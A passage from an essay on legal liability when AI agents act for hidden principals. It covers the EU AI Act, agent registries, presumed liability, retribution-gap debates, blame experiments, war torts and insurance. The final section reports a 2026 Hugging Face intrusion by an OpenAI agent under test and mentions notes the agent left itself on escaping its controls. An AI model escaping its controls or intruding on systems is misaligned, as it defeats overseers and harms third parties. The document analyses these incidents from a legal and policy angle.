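The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to record events automatically. Companies that supply or use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until as late as December 2027. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) argues that an agent no human can stop would breach that requirement. An agent that writes blog posts or files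 complaints on a marketplace is probably not high-risk, so neither rule would have helped Shambaugh or the competitor. Another article of the Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but does not require them to disclose whose it is.

China's Cybersecurity Law isn't specific to AI, but since 2017 it has required network operators to keep logs for at least six months and many online services to check their users' real identities.

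Estonia has come closest to a duty aimed at agents, although its scheme would be optional. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register a unique code for an agent. The bill still needed parliament's approval. Prime Minister Kristen Michal had presented the plan in the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* as a way to make clear who acts for whom and who is ultimately responsible.

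According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), Estonia's government first planned to let people and companies register several agents each, then limited the scheme to one agent per individual. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent eleven pages of criticism. Arne Ansper, one of its managers, said registration wouldn't make an agent secure without strong authentication and a way to sign. The objection is serious because if somebody can copy or steal a registered code, the official record will point to an innocent person.

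In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted agents (Senator Warner's office, 2026). A June draft, described by CyberScoop, would have required providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill focuses on agents that consumers use for shopping and similar tasks. Another bill, covered in MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026), would require AI programs that collect material from websites to disclose their identity and purpose. Neither bill seems designed for a hobbyist's agent with its own blog, and a criminal would presumably ignore both.

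### What it costs to name everyone

Someone asking about an illness, leaving a violent partner or passing documents to a journalist has good reason to use an agent anonymously. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in 1995, and it's hard to see why that protection should end because software helped to write or distribute them. A register of agents would also be a tempting target for thieves, since it would show what each person had delegated. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of company owners, because it interfered too much with privacy.

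The tracing protocol spares ordinary users from having to register or identify themselves to the services their agents visit. But it relies on providers keeping customers' text tied to their accounts, and a government could misuse it. Police could mark a banned news site to find out whose agents read it, just as they could mark a page to find a fraudster's agent. Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised bodies and keep records for audit, but these safeguards offer little protection when the authorised body is the one misusing the protocol.

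Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities, and that an agent could prove a real person is responsible for it without revealing who. This seems the best compromise in countries with independent courts. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a case about anonymous posts on an online message board, a New Jersey appeals court set sensible conditions for releasing a name. The claimant must try to notify the anonymous person, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. Shambaugh could meet the second condition by quoting the blog post, but he might have trouble with the third if much of the post was opinion.

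### Presuming the last known party liable

Another option is for the law to presume that the last known party in the chain is liable until it names the person it was acting for. British traffic law has a similar rule. If a camera records a car speeding, its registered keeper must say who was driving. A keeper who doesn't answer commits an offence, unless they didn't know who the driver was and couldn't reasonably have found out.

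In the broker case, the competitor might use the marketplace's records to trace the job to the rental firm. The firm would be presumed liable, and would escape liability by naming the broker. The broker would then have to name the client, but the client never gave a name, so the broker would pay. That seems fair, because only the broker had the chance to ask who the client was, and it took the money without asking. Unlike market-share liability, the presumption would fall only on parties that had handled the job.

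Holding intermediaries liable for anonymous clients would also give them a reason to collect names, without requiring every user to register with the state. A broker who expects to pay for an anonymous client's lies will ask for identification, charge more or refuse the work.

The rule would need limits. A firm shouldn't be able to escape it by naming a front person or an empty company, so it should have to name someone a court can reach, or at least someone whose identity it had checked with reasonable care. The firm should also be able to defend itself by showing that a thief had used its account. The presumption should probably apply only to businesses that run agents or pass on instructions for money. If it covered model providers, they would have a strong reason to demand a passport from everyone, and people with good reasons for anonymity would lose it. If it covered hobbyists who publish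 free software, many would stop publishing.

A rule that makes a broker answer for a client's fraud because the broker kept poor records should impose financial liability. A criminal court can't convict the broker of the fraud on that basis, although a legislature could make the failure to keep records a separate minor offence.

International law has been more reluctant to shift the burden. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. Nobody established who had laid the mines. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice refused to presume that Albania was responsible just because it controlled the waters. But it allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference, since Albania's control made direct proof hard to obtain. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. The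 clinic survivors can't bring a case there, but their government might be able to if the foreign state has accepted the court's jurisdiction. If the government could show that the drone's instructions came from an office on that state's soil, it could ask the judges to infer that the state knew what the office was doing, even if nobody learned who used the call sign.

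## Whether compensation is enough or someone must be punished

The judges in *Corfu Channel* later ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000. Albania took more than forty years to agree to a settlement, and nobody ever stood trial for laying the mines. If the clinic survivors' government won a similar case, the survivors might also get a late payment from a state and never see anyone punished. Some would probably accept that, but others would want the officer behind the call sign imprisoned, however much money they received.

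A conviction under command responsibility or joint criminal enterprise condemns a person, whereas respondeat superior and the rules for sharing civil liability shift a loss from the victim to someone else, who can pay without admitting anything. Victims can lose compensation when it depends on a conviction. The ICC can order a convicted person to pay reparations, but when its appeals judges acquitted Bemba, the more than 5,000 victims who had taken part in his trial lost any chance of reparations from him.

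### The wish to punish

John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), treats compensation as an easier problem than punishment. If nobody is liable for a robot's accident, a legislature can make the manufacturer strictly liable or set up a public insurance fund. A legislature can't as easily close what he calls the retribution gap, where people look for a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer and there isn't one.

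Danaher argues that people who see harm look for a culprit. Experiments suggest that they care more that the punishment fits the wrong than that it deters others. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish somebody for it. Like Matthias and Sparrow, Danaher thinks that neither the robot nor its makers will often be a fitting target. He adds that retributive blame requires at least gross negligence, and that a large team may share the blame so thinly that no member's share matches the gravity of a death.

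Fining a company may not satisfy people. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, much of the public wanted individual bankers punished as well as their banks. He considers making executives answer for robots under a form of command responsibility, and accepts that this would be fairer if everyone knew the rule in advance. But a strict version could repeat what many people disliked about Yamashita's conviction, and any version would be hard to apply to scattered developers with no visible hierarchy.

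Danaher fears that people will punish someone anyway, or lose respect for courts that punish nobody. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2019) recounts that after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans belonging to a different company, Waymo, and slashed their tyres.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested part of this with a version of Sparrow's story about the surrendering soldiers. Their 307 participants (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) read that a general had sent an aircraft to attack a factory and that its pilot had bombed the soldiers. The pilot was a human in some versions and an AI system in others. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

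The table compares the two versions using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The pooled figures come from an earlier draft by Kneer and Christen (2023).

| Person or pair judged | Pooled | United States | Japan | Germany | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 | More blame for the human than for the machine |
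| General | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 | More blame for sending the machine |
| Both together | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 | No significant difference |

People in all three countries blamed the general more for sending the machine than for sending a human. Unlike the others, the Japanese also held him clearly responsible when he sent a human, which some summaries misreport as treating the two cases alike. The machine got less blame than the human, though its average was still above the midpoint of the scale. The extra blame on the general largely made up for this, so the total hardly changed. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized change in the total but could have missed a small one.

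These results support Danaher's fear of scapegoats more than his picture of people searching in vain for someone to blame, because the participants readily found someone. But Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, not punishment, and calling a machine responsible is very different from wanting it to suffer. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) found that people do want to punish automated systems, even though they don't think the systems have minds and doubt that punishment would deter anything.

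*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared how people judge a human, a company and a robot. Participants thought the act about equally wrong whoever did it. Whether the agent had known of the danger mattered far more, explaining about 19% of the variation that the other factors did not explain. A worse outcome tended to increase the blame on humans and companies but reduce the blame on robots. When the damage is severe, a company therefore has a reason to present the decision as its software's.

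In a laboratory experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. This is in tension with the extra blame people placed on the general who sent a machine. People may judge a commander in a war story more harshly than they punish someone in a laboratory. Neither study hid the principal's identity.

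### Whether the wish deserves satisfaction

Kraaijeveld replies to Danaher that wanting to punish someone is no evidence that the punishment would be right. He relies on the philosopher Isaac Wiegman's argument that anger probably evolved because retaliation had useful effects, such as deterring attacks. People would therefore feel that punishment is good in itself, whether or not it is. Kraaijeveld concludes that when a robot has done harm and nobody is to blame, people should try to control this feeling, as they would an unwanted prejudice.

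If this argument works, it also undermines the wish to see a murderer suffer for its own sake, which many people would find harder to give up. But Kraaijeveld's conclusion doesn't need it. Someone who believes the guilty deserve to suffer has no reason to want an innocent person to suffer, and Danaher concedes that in such a case nobody is escaping deserved punishment. Survivors can't know that nobody is to blame while the principal stays hidden, however, and asking them to calm down before anyone has investigated would benefit a guilty principal.

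Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of high standing could voluntarily accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did, as a condition of holding office. A general who had promised this could reasonably be expected to apologise and resign. Prison would be harder to justify, because the promise doesn't make the general guilty of anything. A principal who wants to stay hidden could also pay someone else to make the promise.

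*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written soon after the July intrusion, proposes that both civil and criminal law treat anyone who deploys a model as having done whatever the model does. One commenter answered that if his dog bit someone, he should pay for the stitches, but it would be deranged to treat him as if he had bitten the victim. That seems right, because paying settles who bears the cost, and convicting him of the bite would misdescribe what he did.

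### The nearest human

A court or the public may also punish the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how blame for a failure of an automated system tends to fall on the human closest to it, who may have had little control. She named the pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who were used to automation and suddenly had to fly with unreliable readings after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.

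After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. She had been streaming a show, so she was partly to blame, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of drivers.

In the clinic case, the local commander is the most likely scapegoat. Witnesses may have seen the launch, and local police can arrest the commander, while the office that set the task is abroad. OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised on 27 June that stopping the run wasn't necessary, could be in a similar position. Their decision is easy to criticise because it has a date. The people who decided how much monitoring the tests needed may not have made any single decision an investigator can point to. An inquiry should therefore work out what each person could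 see and change before it decides whose mistake was worst.

### Payment by states without a guilty individual

*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposes that states should have to pay for serious violations of humanitarian law, whether or not any individual is guilty. It calls these violations "war torts", a category alongside war crimes. For autonomous weapons, Crootof would make the state strictly liable, so survivors wouldn't have to prove who had been careless, which Crootof thinks would be nearly impossible. Strict liability would also give states a reason to use such weapons less. Under a negligence rule, a state could avoid paying by showing that it had taken care, even if it had no good reason to send the weapon.

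Crootof's main example is Iran Air Flight 655. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, using the Aegis combat system, mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States offered compensation soon afterwards and in 1996 agreed to pay $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the navy didn't publicly punish anyone. Crootof infers that states may object to moral blame more than to paying. If so, victims or their families might receive more money, and sooner, under a scheme that doesn't require an admission of fault.

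Some survivors would find compensation alone inadequate. American forces have often paid civilians without accepting liability, and one voucher from Afghanistan lists the death of a wife with a quantity of one and a unit price of $2,500. A war torts treaty could require an apology and a public account of what went wrong without requiring a conviction, and these would cost little more.

A reasonable mistake about a target may not violate humanitarian law, so the 2016 proposal might not cover the clinic strike if the office had been careful and the clinic had moved in that morning. Crootof (2022), in a later article also called *War Torts*, would make states pay for lawful acts that harm civilians too. That would cover the strike but require much more of states. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, adds that states now tend to set up one-off bodies, such as the proposed claims commission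 for Ukraine, which help only particular, politically popular groups of victims.

Concealment is harder to deal with. Crootof would attribute a weapon's acts to the state that deploys it, but accepts that this is more complicated when a non-state group does so. A non-state group deployed the weapon in the clinic case, so a treaty would help those survivors only if it also made suppliers liable.

### When nobody can pay

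State immunity stops many claims before a court looks at the facts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes. Acting from abroad can also help a state avoid a claim. A man in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. In 2017 an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of his claim because the alleged tort took place partly abroad, and the relevant exception to immunity covers only torts committed entirely in the United States. English appeals judges allowed a similar claim against Bahrain to proceed in 2024.

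A private principal may have too little money for the threat of paying compensation to make it take precautions. Suppose a firm with assets of $100,000 runs an agent that has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage. Safeguards costing $30,000 would cut the chance to 2%, and they are worth buying because they reduce the expected damage from $100,000 to $20,000. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected payout without safeguards is only $10,000, and it won't spend $30,000 to avoid that. If it cares only about average costs, it would need assets of nearly $370,000 before the safeguards saved it money.

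Hiding has a similar effect. Suppose the firm could pay the full $1 million, but victims have only a one-in-five chance of identifying it. Its expected payout without safeguards is $20,000, still less than the cost of the safeguards. A court could correct this by multiplying the damages by five when it caught such a firm, but only if the firm could pay $5 million.

Compulsory insurance would help when the firm can't afford to compensate victims. An insurer covering the full $1 million would have to charge about $100,000 without safeguards and $20,000 with them, so the firm would save $80,000 in premiums by spending $30,000 on safeguards. The insurer would also want to know who its customer was.

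Insurance may not pay, however. Liability policies usually exclude harm the policyholder intended, so they wouldn't cover a client who wanted the false reports. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general business policies. Victims' own insurance may not pay either. Lloyd's of London told its insurers in 2022 to exclude certain state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies, so whether a victim gets paid can depend on who the hidden principal was.

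Punishment is therefore useful even to people who don't care about retribution. Prison can deter a principal who has no money to lose, although a prosecutor must still find the principal and prove fault. Punishing companies deters less. Commenters on the no-fault proposal expected people to set up limited companies just to absorb the liability, and a fine has little effect on a company with no assets.

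### What has followed the incidents of summer 2026

Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve evidence of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records in AI agent hacking probe* (Mack, 3 August 2026). They wanted all the records, including notes the agent had left itself on escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026).

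Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* described the request as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

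The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, has served the company with an investigative subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

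California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November he sued to force the company to change its business practices, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A court order requiring such changes would not compensate a victim or convict anyone of a crime. It could still be the most useful remedy for an intrusion that nobody seems to have wanted, because it could make the next test safer. Hugging Face could perhaps sue for the cost of its clean-up, though one commenter on the no-fault proposal suggested that companies like it gain more from staying on cooperative terms.

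All these measures target companies that identified themselves. Another company in OpenAI's position might decide it is safer to keep quiet. Regulators could reduce that temptation by punishing companies less if they come forward. The US Justice Department's criminal division already has a policy of not prosecuting many companies that promptly report their own offences, cooperate and repair the harm. A similar policy for AI incidents could reduce the punishment but leave victims free to claim damages.
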